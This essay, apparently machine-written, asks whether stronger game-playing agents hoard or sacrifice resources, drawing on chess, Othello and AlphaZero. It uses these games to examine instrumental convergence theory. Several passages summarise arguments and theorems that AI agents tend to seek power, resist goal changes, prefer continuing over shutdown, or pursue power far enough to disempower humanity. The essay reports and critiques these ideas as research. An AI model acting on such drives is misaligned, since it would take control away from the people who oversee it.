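# Do stronger game-playing agents accumulate more resources or sacrifice them more?

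## The question, and how game programs choose moves

Game-playing agents are computer programs that pick moves in games such as chess, Go and StarCraft. Most of these games give each player resources, which are countable things that help towards winning, such as pieces, territory, money or workers. The best programs now play far above human level, and many of their games are recorded, so researchers can check how players use resources differently as play improves.

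The question is simplest in chess. If two chess programs, one much stronger than the other, each play many games against comparable opponents, which has more pieces on the board at move 30, and which more often gives a piece away on purpose? The stronger program could be the answer to both. It might have more pieces at move 30 because its opponents blunder theirs, and it might also deliberately give away more of its own than the weaker program does.

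### Search and evaluation

Chess programs since the 1950s have combined two parts, which Plaat (2026) describes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function gives a position a number for how good it is. A program needs the evaluation because chess is too large to search to the end. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side therefore leads to roughly a thousand positions, and three moves by each side to roughly a billion.

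Minimax is the classic way to join the two parts. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a fixed search depth. It applies the evaluation function to every position at the bottom, then works back up, taking the lowest value where the opponent moves and the highest where it moves itself. It plays the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best replies. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

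Programmers count search depth in half-moves, each of which is one player's turn. A plain minimax search needs depth 9 to find a forced mate in five, according to the developers of Stockfish, the open-source program that dominates computer chess. They also warn against taking modern depth figures literally, because Stockfish drops most lines early and follows a few much further than the stated depth. At a nominal depth of 50, it considers only about 1.5 moves per turn on average. A higher depth still means more search, but it isn't the exact number of half-moves the program looks ahead.

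In self-play learning, a program learns its evaluation function from its own games instead of using a handwritten one. A neural network starts with random settings and plays both sides of a great many games. After each game, training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move choices closer to those the search selected. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

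AlphaZero is the best-known product of this method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained it by scoring each game −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, with no points for pieces. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It uses Monte Carlo tree search rather than minimax, sampling promising lines and leaving many moves untried.

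### Counting material

Chess players measure material, the total value of a player's pieces, in pawns. The usual scale values a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, but *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) cites a manual that values a knight or bishop at 3.5, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9.5 or 10.

A material count is meaningful only in a quiet position, where no exchange is under way. Pav gives the example of an opening in which White has just taken a knight and Black will retake on the next move, so White's three-point lead will disappear. For the same reason, giving up material counts as a sacrifice only if the player does not get equal material back soon after. The player must also gain some other advantage, called compensation, such as an attack on the king or freer movement. A program gives up a piece on purpose if its search included the capture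 and still ranked the move first. If the search missed the capture, the move was a blunder.

Material leads take time to appear, at least between good players. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, examined 350 games by human masters, most of them from tournaments of the 1910s and 1920s, and found that either side had won material by move 20 in only 98. When White was one pawn ahead at that point, it won 27 more games per hundred than it lost. The figure for Black was 21. Because early leads are this uncommon, a material count at move 30 will probably show no difference in many games between well-matched players, so any study of the question needs a lot of games.

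Shannon's paper contains the standard example of a program that mostly counts material. His evaluation function, seen from White's side, is:

f = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, W is pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward or isolated pawns), and M is legal moves. The 200 for the king makes checkmate outweigh everything else. Shannon offered the formula as an illustration and described the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates. With these weights, White would need 30 more legal moves than Black to make up for a missing knight, which is about as many as a player has in total in a typical position.

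A program with this formula still gives up pieces. Shannon said it would "readily sacrifice a queen" to win more material later or to give mate, provided the whole sequence fell within its search. But it cannot, except by luck, give up a knight for an attack whose gains come two moves beyond its search depth, because the formula has no term for an attack. Programmers can make such a program stronger in two ways, which affect sacrifice differently. Deeper search lets it find more distant gains, and a better evaluation function can count the compensation for a sacrifice while the gains are still beyond the search.

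Since then the link between evaluation and piece counts has weakened. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat still added up hand-chosen features, including piece values, as Silver and colleagues describe. In December 2022 Stockfish's developers changed the meaning of a +1 score from a one-pawn lead to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, replaced the last of the handwritten evaluation with neural networks. The developers trained the network for the current version, Stockfish 19, on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another program, Leela.

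This history affects what we can learn from a program's habits. A program that uses Shannon's formula collects pieces because a programmer gave them values, whereas AlphaZero would collect them because having them was associated with winning. Pav sees the same difficulty in estimating piece values from games played by computers, and suggests using programs without built-in values.

### What an Elo rating measures

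The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which comes from results alone. If two players have ratings s₁ and s₂, and p is the first player's chance of winning, then

p / (1 − p) = 10^((s₁ − s₂)/400)

A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one. Ratings are meaningful only as differences between players rated in the same pool.

Pohl (2026), who runs a testing site for chess programs, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905 and Stockfish 16, from 2023, at 3811. With a draw counted as half a win, this 94-point gap predicts that the older version will score about 37%. It scored 36.9% over 3,000 games, which agrees with the prediction because Pohl calculates the ratings from those games. Pohl calls the ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, to separate them from human ratings, which no longer mean anything for programs this strong. The ratings also depend on the conditions of play. Top programs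 draw nearly every game from a balanced position, so Pohl starts them from openings that favor White. In these tests, White won 36.4% of the games and Black won 0.1%.

A rating contains no information about material, so researchers can measure strength from game results, count pieces from the game records, and compare the two.

### Four meanings of accumulation

"Accumulating resources" can mean having more at a given moment (a larger stock) or earning more over time (a larger income). It can also mean denying resources to the opponent, or taking more than the agent needs to reach its goal (a surplus).

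Chess has stocks but almost no income, since a player can gain a piece only by promoting a pawn that reaches the far side of the board. A capture in chess is pure denial because it shrinks the opponent's stock without adding to the capturer's. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a captured piece changes sides, so one capture both denies and gains. An even trade shrinks both players' stocks and leaves the lead unchanged, so a program that often trades pieces evenly will have few pieces at move 30 without being behind.

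A small invented game shows how different measures of accumulation can give opposite answers. The first player to pay 200 coins wins. Each starts with 100 coins and one worker, every worker brings in 10 coins a minute, and a further worker costs 50. One agent, the saver, buys nothing, while the other, the investor, spends all its coins at the start on two more workers. After three minutes the saver holds 130 coins and the investor 90, but the investor earns 30 a minute and the saver 10. The investor has 210 coins at minute 7 and wins, three minutes before the saver would have reached 200. A researcher who counted coins at minute 3 would conclude that the better player accumulates less, while one who measured income would conclude that it accumulates more. If the researcher counts workers at their purchase price along with coins, the two agents are level at 150 just after the investor's purchase,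 and the investor is ahead from the first minute on.

Suppose instead that the investor buys only one worker and spends the other 50 coins on a raid that destroys the saver's worker. The investor now earns 20 coins a minute and needs ten minutes to reach 200. It has fewer coins and less income than it would have had without the raid, but the saver, which still buys nothing, is stuck at 100 coins and can no longer win. The original investor would have a surplus if it waited until minute 10 to pay. It would then hold 300 coins, 100 more than it needs to win. Stock, income and denial can all be part of ordinary good play, but the extra 100 coins would do nothing for the investor's goal.

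### Why a game might count as a test

Interest in the question comes largely from arguments about advanced AI. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, lists acquiring resources among those means, along with self-preservation and self-improvement. The thesis is about most goals, so it allows exceptions, and it does not require a separate desire to hoard. The article *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a chess program that protects its pawns in most positions but gives one up whenever that makes checkmate more likely.

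A game can serve as a limited test of the thesis because it separates the goal from the means of reaching it. In chess, only checkmate wins, and the rules give no credit for extra pieces. If programs trained only on game results still gather pieces, and gather more as they get stronger, the likely reason is that pieces help them win. The test is limited because ordinary chess programs all have the same goal, while the thesis is about what agents with very different goals have in common.

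There are three views on what such a test would show. The first is that stronger agents gather more resources, in games as elsewhere. The second is that they give up resources more readily, because they are better at turning them into a win. The third is that the question cannot be answered by studying games, because each game's rules determine in advance what its resources are good for.

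## The view that stronger agents gather more

One reason to expect stronger agents to gather more is that resources help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on Omohundro's website, gives the argument as follows: if your goal is to play good chess and more resources help you play better, "then you should try to get more resources." The post includes similar arguments for copying yourself, improving your algorithms and resisting changes to your goal.

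In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". So a chess program that gives up material to force checkmate is not a counterexample.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The superintelligent will* that some means make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His argument applies to agents above a threshold, those with "a sufficient level of intelligence". Extending it to a comparison of stronger and weaker players requires the further assumption that better agents find useful means more reliably. For example, a weak chess player has as much reason as a strong one to take an undefended rook, but may not notice it.

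Omohundro meant physical and computational resources, which lie outside the game. An ordinary chess program cannot acquire these because it can only make legal moves. Pieces on the board can stand in for them only if the same reasoning applies inside the game.

### Having resources and pursuing them

Bostrom argues that because resources would help an agent, the agent will probably pursue them. Gallow objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take up their time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. He could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

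Thorstad separates three claims. The weakest is that certain things would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue those things, and the strongest is that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments about catastrophe need the strongest claim, but Thorstad argues that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence don't establish it.

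A chess program trained only on results has no other values to weigh against winning, but Gallow's point about the drawbacks of gathering resources still applies. Capturing a pawn uses up a move and may take the queen away from defending its king. An extra pawn is worth having in nearly every position, but going after it is worthwhile only in some. A stronger program is better at telling these positions apart, so it might take more pawns or fewer than a weaker one. Chess also limits the answer to Thorstad's question of how far an agent will go, since a player can at most keep all its own pieces, capture everything except the enemy king and promote its pawns.

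### A formula for power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the informal argument into a theorem. The paper models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

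Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R is a reward function picked at random. V* is the total discounted reward an optimal agent with that reward function would collect from s onward, and E is the average over all possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, because the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

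Money adds to an agent's POWER only if the agent can use it to reach states that various goals would reward. The formula doesn't count possessions themselves, so coins in a vault that the agent can never open add nothing.

### Why most goals favor more options

A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room with one exit, and the right path leads to a room with three. Each exit leads to a different ending, where the agent stays forever and collects the same reward at every step. The rooms give no reward, and each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

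The left room leads to only one ending, whose reward averages 1/2, so that room's POWER is 1/2. From the right room the agent can choose the best of three endings. The highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 3/4, so that room's POWER is 3/4. With two endings it would be 2/3, as in an example that Turner and colleagues work through, and with four it would be 4/5, so each extra ending adds less than the one before.

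The agent heads for whichever of the four endings has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so 3/4 of goals favor going right and 1/4 favor going left. The 3/4 share matches the POWER of the right room only because the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most rewards were close to 0, POWER would be lower, but 3/4 of goals would still favor going right.

The theorem uses a symmetry between goals, so it doesn't depend on any particular way of picking them at random. For example, if a goal gives the left ending 9 and the three right endings 2, 5 and 7, an optimal agent goes left. If we swap the 9 with any of the other numbers, an optimal agent goes right instead. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four endings, 6 put the 9 on the left and 18 put it on the right. The rearrangements of any four different numbers favor the right path by the same three-to-one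 ratio.

For Turner and colleagues, "most" goals means most of these rearrangements. Their general result applies when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, once the states are relabeled. In that case, at least as many rearrangements favor the action with more options as favor the other. In their Pac-Man example, if a ghost catches the player, the game stays in one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other states within reach. For an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run, most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's actual score.

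### Options, resources and how to count them

Gallow also starts from random desires, and finds that for any two acts, they are as likely to favor one as the other. This seems to conflict with the theorem, but the two results are consistent if we distinguish complete plans from first steps. At the fork, going to the left ending and going to the first right ending are equally likely to be the better plan. But three of the four complete plans begin by going right, so an agent with random desires usually goes right.

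Gallow accepts this effect and describes an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and the agent must take the last one if it gets that far, an agent with a random favorite has a nine in ten chance of needing to wait on the first day. Gallow doesn't find a similar bias toward resources, or even toward survival. For example, an agent might be able to stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with the same choice each time it survives. Playing offers more choices later, so other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, even though it may die.

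In chess, a player can have more resources without having many more options. A queen trapped behind its own pawns adds nine points of material but few legal moves. Gallow also found that agents with random desires tend to favor acts that leave less to chance, which complicates any prediction about piece counts. Trading queens reduces later choices but often makes the game more predictable, so one of Gallow's two biases would count against the trade and the other would favor it.

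Thorstad goes further and doubts that counting states can predict behavior at all. In his example, engineers replace an agent's shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor entering it. Engineers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead value all the sheep-counting states about equally, the number of states was a poor guide from the start. Likewise, if the three endings on the right of the fork differ only in name, every goal values them equally, and the share of goals that favor going right drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

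In chess, the answer depends on what counts as an ending. Suppose goals can depend on the exact final position. A player who still has a knight can lose it later, while a player who has lost one can get it back only by promoting a pawn. Keeping the knight therefore leaves more final positions within reach, so most goals of this kind should favor keeping one's own pieces. The same reasoning doesn't directly support capturing the opponent's pieces, because a capture rules out the final positions that contain the captured piece. A capture would increase the player's options only if the enemy piece was restricting them. If goals can depend only on whether the game is won, drawn or lost, an extra knight usually makes no new ending possible, but it still matters because it changes the chances of each result.

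### Which agents the theorems cover

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in fully observable environments with a finite number of states. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when superhuman. Their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents "tend to seek power by accumulating resources", at the expense of other agents.

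Even for optimal agents, the move that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and access to three endings, and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and access to two of the same three. The move toward more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour. A chess program that can win quickly may be in a similar position, because the winning attack leaves it fewer options than collecting pawns would, but it needs only one of them.

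The paper also considers agents that play less than optimally. One region might have two endings that are easy to reach, while another has three, two of which each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that learns by trial and error will probably never find those two, so it has more usable power in the first region, where it can reach two endings instead of one. An optimal agent has more in the second region because it can reach all three endings there.

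Power in this sense increases with skill even if nothing else changes. If each of the five endings gives a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random can expect 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of them can expect 3/4, and an optimal agent can expect 5/6. By analogy, a better chess player can do more with the same pieces. This weakens the inference that stronger agents accumulate more, because a player who gains skill may need less extra material.

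Later work relaxed the requirement of optimal play. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) considered decision procedures ranging from optimal to random, including ones that learn from experience. They found that a procedure tends to seek power if it is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices. This extends the theory to many more agents, so an agent may not need to be especially good at its task to have this tendency. However, the result doesn't show that the tendency grows with ability.

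Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examined what happens when training has shaped an agent's goal. They considered every goal for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. Several goals usually fit. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far end of the training levels, so an agent that reached it might have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

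Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards for states it never visited in training don't affect how it behaved there, so rearranging them gives another goal that fits that behavior. Suppose that by carrying on, the agent could reach n states that it can return to again and again. A patient agent can collect the reward of such a state many times but the reward for shutdown only once, so it will choose shutdown only if that reward is larger than each of the others. For every goal that favors shutdown, swapping the shutdown reward with each of the others gives n goals that favor carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals therefore favor carrying on, or 3/4 when there are three such states, as at the fork.

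The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal picked at random from those that fit its training, and that nothing it saw in training is reachable from the new situation. It also assumes a patient agent, a finite environment and no negative rewards. Chess programs match these conditions poorly. They meet new positions in almost every game, but the rules score the results just as they did in training, which leaves much less room for a different goal. Being checkmated is the closest equivalent to shutdown in chess, and training already teaches programs to avoid it. The result is also not directly about resources.

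Thorstad objects to the use of rearranged goals in general. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could in principle hold those values the other way round, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have done so. Learning and upbringing make some goals far more likely than others. The objection is even stronger for AlphaZero, because DeepMind chose its goal. The share of imaginary goals that favor keeping pieces is therefore weak evidence of how AlphaZero plays. A better reason to expect AlphaZero to keep its pieces is that material helps with its actual goal, as Slater's figures for early pawn leads suggest.

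### Near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the thesis. Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation that gives more power. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, whatever its goals. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may have this effect, though only as an idealization. In chess, a free extra queen comes close to having this effect, because it helps a player who wants to win, while a player who wants to lose can give it back.

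Most choices involve tradeoffs, however, and in those cases power may not determine what an agent chooses. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals. We can apply the proof to the three results of a chess game. In one position, a player can rule out any one result, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, the player can raise the chance of any one result to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

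| Player's goal | Chance of success if the player can rule out one result | Chance of success if the player can raise one result to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| At least a draw | 100% | 80% |
| A win | 50% | 60% |

A player who needs only a draw should choose the first position, and one who must win should choose the second, so neither gives more power for every goal. A solid position with an extra pawn and a risky attack with one pawn fewer could differ in much the same way. If so, we can't predict which a strong player will prefer without knowing what result it needs.

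Tarsney argues that the thesis predicts behavior best when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Pursuing such power would serve nearly any goal, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too much sacrifice. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, none of which can hope to dominate.

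Both situations occur in chess. In the opening of a game between equally strong programs, neither can force a particular result, and taking a pawn may or may not be worthwhile. Later, a large material lead can give one side complete control, so almost any player that can find moves leading to such an advantage should want to play them. A grandmaster facing a beginner has something like this control from the first move and so, by Tarsney's own exception, has little reason to collect more pieces first.

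Tarsney leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But chess players want opposite results, so one side can be certain of winning only if the other can't prevent it. This gives players a reason to capture enemy pieces that did not follow from counting final positions.

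### What the view predicts for games

A chess program can try to win in many ways, such as attacking the king, promoting a pawn or reaching a won endgame, and extra material helps with most of them. If the view is right, programs that plan better should more often take steps that are useful in many plans. Against comparable opponents, stronger programs should therefore take more of the material that is safe to take, lose less of their own and build larger leads.

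The fixed supply of pieces limits how we can test whether stronger programs gather more. When two equal programs play each other and take turns with White, their average material lead is zero however strong they are, because one side's lead is the other's deficit. Researchers need to compare programs of different strength against the same opponents, or count the total material left on the board. That total could fall as play improves, even if both sides value material more, because each also gets better at capturing. In StarCraft, both players can build up their economies at once, so two strong players can both accumulate more than two weaker ones would.

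Ordinary chess programs all share one goal, so matches between them can't show whether material is useful for most goals. To test that, researchers have to keep the rules and change the goal. Some have done this with random evaluation functions and with a version of Stockfish that tries to advance its king.

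## The view that stronger agents give up resources more readily

A chess program counts pieces because it usually can't calculate who will win. If it could search every line to the end of the game, each position would have one of three values (win, draw or loss), and the piece count would add nothing. It would give up its queen for any forced win. It might also give up its queen for nothing, as long as the position stayed won, because keeping the queen and losing it would have the same value. Real programs fall between this perfect player and one that can only count. On this view, programs rely less on the count as they get closer to perfect play, so they give up material more readily.

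Suppose a program has two estimates of its winning chances, one from counting material and one from judging the position in other ways. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent. The most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance, so if the variances are equal, each estimate gets half the weight. If training then cuts the variance of the second estimate to a quarter of what it was, the material count's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/5, even though the count is as accurate as before.

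Material is also insurance. An extra knight will still be useful if an attack fails, so a player has a good reason to keep it unless they can calculate that the attack wins without it.

Chess players used to think of computers as pawn-grabbers that took almost any pawn on offer and then had to defend a bad position. Shannon's formula for evaluating positions encourages this habit, because it values a pawn as highly as ten extra legal moves. AlphaZero is a better test of whether stronger agents give up resources more readily, because no programmer told it what a pawn was worth.

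### How AlphaZero's evaluation changed during training

AlphaZero's neural network scores each position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win), without giving reasons. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined how well familiar chess concepts could predict that score, and how this changed as the network learned. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps, each of which adjusted the network using 4,096 positions from its own games, and saved copies of the network along the way.

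They then took 100,000 positions from human games and scored each for six concepts, using parts of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. The concepts were material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and imbalance, which covers combinations of pieces such as a pair of bishops. For each saved copy of the network, they fitted this formula:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

Here v is the network's evaluation, c₁ to c₆ are the six scores, w₁ to w₆ are their weights and b is a constant. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. McGrath and colleagues divided each score by its standard deviation, so a weight shows how much the evaluation responds to a typical change in that concept. They used the same positions for every copy, so any change in the weights comes from a change in the network.

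Before training, none of the weights differed detectably from zero. The weights for material and space did after 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did after 8,000, but rose substantially only from 32,000 steps onward. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network learned the importance of material mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and refined it afterward.

If the second view is right, the weight of material should fall later in training. ChessBase, the company that supplied the study's human games, says in its summary, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), that the plot of the weights shows material "decreases in importance later in training" as king safety and other more sophisticated concepts rise. The paper's discussion covers the rise of the other concepts but doesn't mention a fall in material, and ChessBase doesn't say how large the fall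 was. The reported fall fits the second view but is thin support for such a central claim. The weights also describe the network's evaluation before any search, so they don't directly show which moves AlphaZero will play.

In a second experiment, McGrath and colleagues tried to reconstruct Stockfish's material score from the activity in each of the network's 20 layers. After about 100,000 training steps, the score became harder to recover from the later layers. In the first version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) connected this with *Game Changer* (2019), a book on AlphaZero's games by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. Their analysis suggested that AlphaZero treats material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8.

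AlphaZero probably didn't lose track of the pieces, because a plain count of each side's pieces remained easy to recover from every layer throughout training. Stockfish's material score differs from that count because it includes adjustments for the position. The later layers may also have kept Stockfish's score in a form too complex for the simple method to read.

### What a former world champion saw

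The study also compared how different versions of AlphaZero played. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, looked at 100 games from each of three pairings before seeing the other results.

| Training steps | Result for the later version | Kramnik's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | Won all 100 | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions and loses pieces in bad exchanges |
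| 32,000 and 64,000 | Won 79, drew 20, lost 1 | The earlier version underestimates the later one's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimates its own attacks |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Won 52, lost 8 | The later version sometimes accepts the earlier one's sacrifices, defends well and wins with the extra material |

As the second view predicts, the stronger version in the second pairing gives up material for attacks that the weaker version doesn't see coming. In the third pairing, however, Kramnik describes the weaker version as making the sacrifices and the stronger version as taking the material and keeping it. Kramnik gave impressions rather than counts, so we can't say which version sacrificed more often overall. But his account suggests that AlphaZero first learned to hold on to material, then to give it up, and later learned which sacrifices don't work.

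### What a queen can buy

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, give an example of what AlphaZero can get in return for a queen. They searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human games seem to lack and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

In one puzzle, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square near the center. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 first. If Black drives it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop goes to e3 after all. Each side has spent one extra move, and the only difference is that Black's h-pawn, which will shelter the king, has moved forward one square.

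In one of the lines that AlphaZero calculated, Black now castles and the following exchanges take place:

1. White's knight takes a knight on d4, a black pawn retakes, and White's queen takes that pawn.
2. Black moves the other knight to g4, which opens a line for a black bishop to attack the queen.
3. White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight with a pawn.
4. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

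White has lost a queen and a knight, worth 12 points on the usual scale, and has captured two knights, a bishop and a pawn, worth 10. A program that only added up piece values would score White as two points behind.

In return, White has a central bishop on the long diagonal leading to Black's castled king, and Black no longer has the bishop that guarded this diagonal. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable while White brings out the remaining pieces, and Schut and colleagues judge that White is better. If White had put the bishop on e3 immediately, the same sacrifice would lose because Black's pawn would still be on h7.

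AlphaZero didn't play this line in a game. In the main line it calculates, Black avoids the queen sacrifice by exchanging knights earlier. The possibility still affects the choice of move, because putting the bishop on g5 makes the sacrifice work if Black allows it.

In another puzzle, White is down only a pawn. AlphaZero, playing White, slowly advances the pawns in front of its king to gain space rather than hurrying to win the pawn back, while Black's pieces have few useful moves. The grandmaster who studied the position remarked that Black had "zero counterplay" and found the same first move, but missed some of the follow-up.

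From examples like these, Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero places less importance on material than human players do, and more on space and active pieces. However, they selected the puzzles for being unusual. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and kept only ideas that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games. The puzzles show that AlphaZero can find sacrifices that grandmasters miss, but not how often it sacrifices or whether it does so more than a weaker program. That comparison would require counting sacrifices by engines of different strength.

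### Othello, where early discs can be a burden

Othello supports the second view more clearly, even though the player with the most discs at the end wins. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's color, and every trapped disc flips to that color. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, usually because the board is full.

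Rosenbloom (1981), in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, calls the obvious beginner's strategy of flipping as many discs as possible on every move "a miserable failure". Rosenbloom's program, Iago, won a tournament in Santa Cruz in January 1981 with eight wins out of eight. In one of those games, Iago trailed The Moor by 2 discs to 32 after 30 moves and went on to win 51–13.

The Moor's lead in discs was worth little because Iago could flip them back, and it was harmful because it left The Moor with almost no choice of moves. Every move must capture at least one disc, and Iago had only two left to capture. Iago could therefore control where The Moor played. Rosenbloom thinks The Moor probably wasn't following a pure disc-maximizing strategy, but was greedy enough to show what was wrong with one.

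Rosenbloom had already learned a similar lesson from Iago's own defeats. The version that entered a tournament in June 1980 gave each square a value and added up the values of the squares it held. Corners were worth a lot, because an opponent can never flip a disc there, and squares that tend to give the opponent a corner were worth less. This program did respectably against other programs but lost to both human entrants. Against Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion, it ran out of legal moves, which let Inoue play six times in a row, and it lost 43–21.

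The improved Iago used a different evaluation, based on current mobility, potential mobility, and the stability of discs on the edges and in the interior, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Stability means safety from being flipped, so the evaluation still favored discs that Iago was likely to keep. The new version also ran on a different computer, so the evaluation may not account for the whole improvement. But Rosenbloom notes that computing power was not the main factor in the success of Othello programs, since several of the best ran on microcomputers.

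However, the strength of a position depends on where the discs are and which moves they allow, not on having few of them. Rosenbloom describes a position in which Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, both of which let White take a corner. A program that only tried to have fewer discs would misjudge this position as badly as a greedy program misjudged the one in The Moor's game.

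Later programs learned these distinctions from data. Michael Buro's Logistello beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* explains how a statistical procedure, rather than the programmer, set the weights in its evaluation. The source code that Buro (2002) released has tables of values for patterns of discs along whole rows, columns and diagonals, with separate tables for different stages of the game. The value of a disc in Logistello therefore depends on the discs around it and on how much of the game is left.

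Buro (1995) describes an earlier experiment, from 1984, in which Mitchell used regression to find out which features of a position predict the difference in discs at the end of the game. With this method, early discs count in a position's favor only if they tend to lead to more discs at the end.

In 77 recorded games from the Santa Cruz tournament, winners finished ahead by an average of 27.9 discs, or roughly 46 to 18 on a full board. A strong Othello player can therefore seem to gather discs or avoid them, depending on when we count. As with the investor in the invented coin game, having few discs partway through can be part of the quickest way to finish with many.

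Supporters of the first view could also cite Othello. Legal moves are countable and help a player win, so they are a resource too, and Iago played to increase them. Strong Othello programs give up discs and gain legal moves. Turner and colleagues' formula for POWER likewise measures what an agent can reach rather than what it holds. The second view is right about discs, but Othello doesn't show that stronger programs give less weight to resources in general.

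### Sacrifices as purchases

A similar objection applies to chess, where sacrificing a piece doesn't show that a player cares little about material. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for sacrificing material: a concrete tactical one, such as a mating attack, or a lasting improvement in the position. In either case, a player can value the lost piece as highly as anyone else and still think the exchange is worth it.

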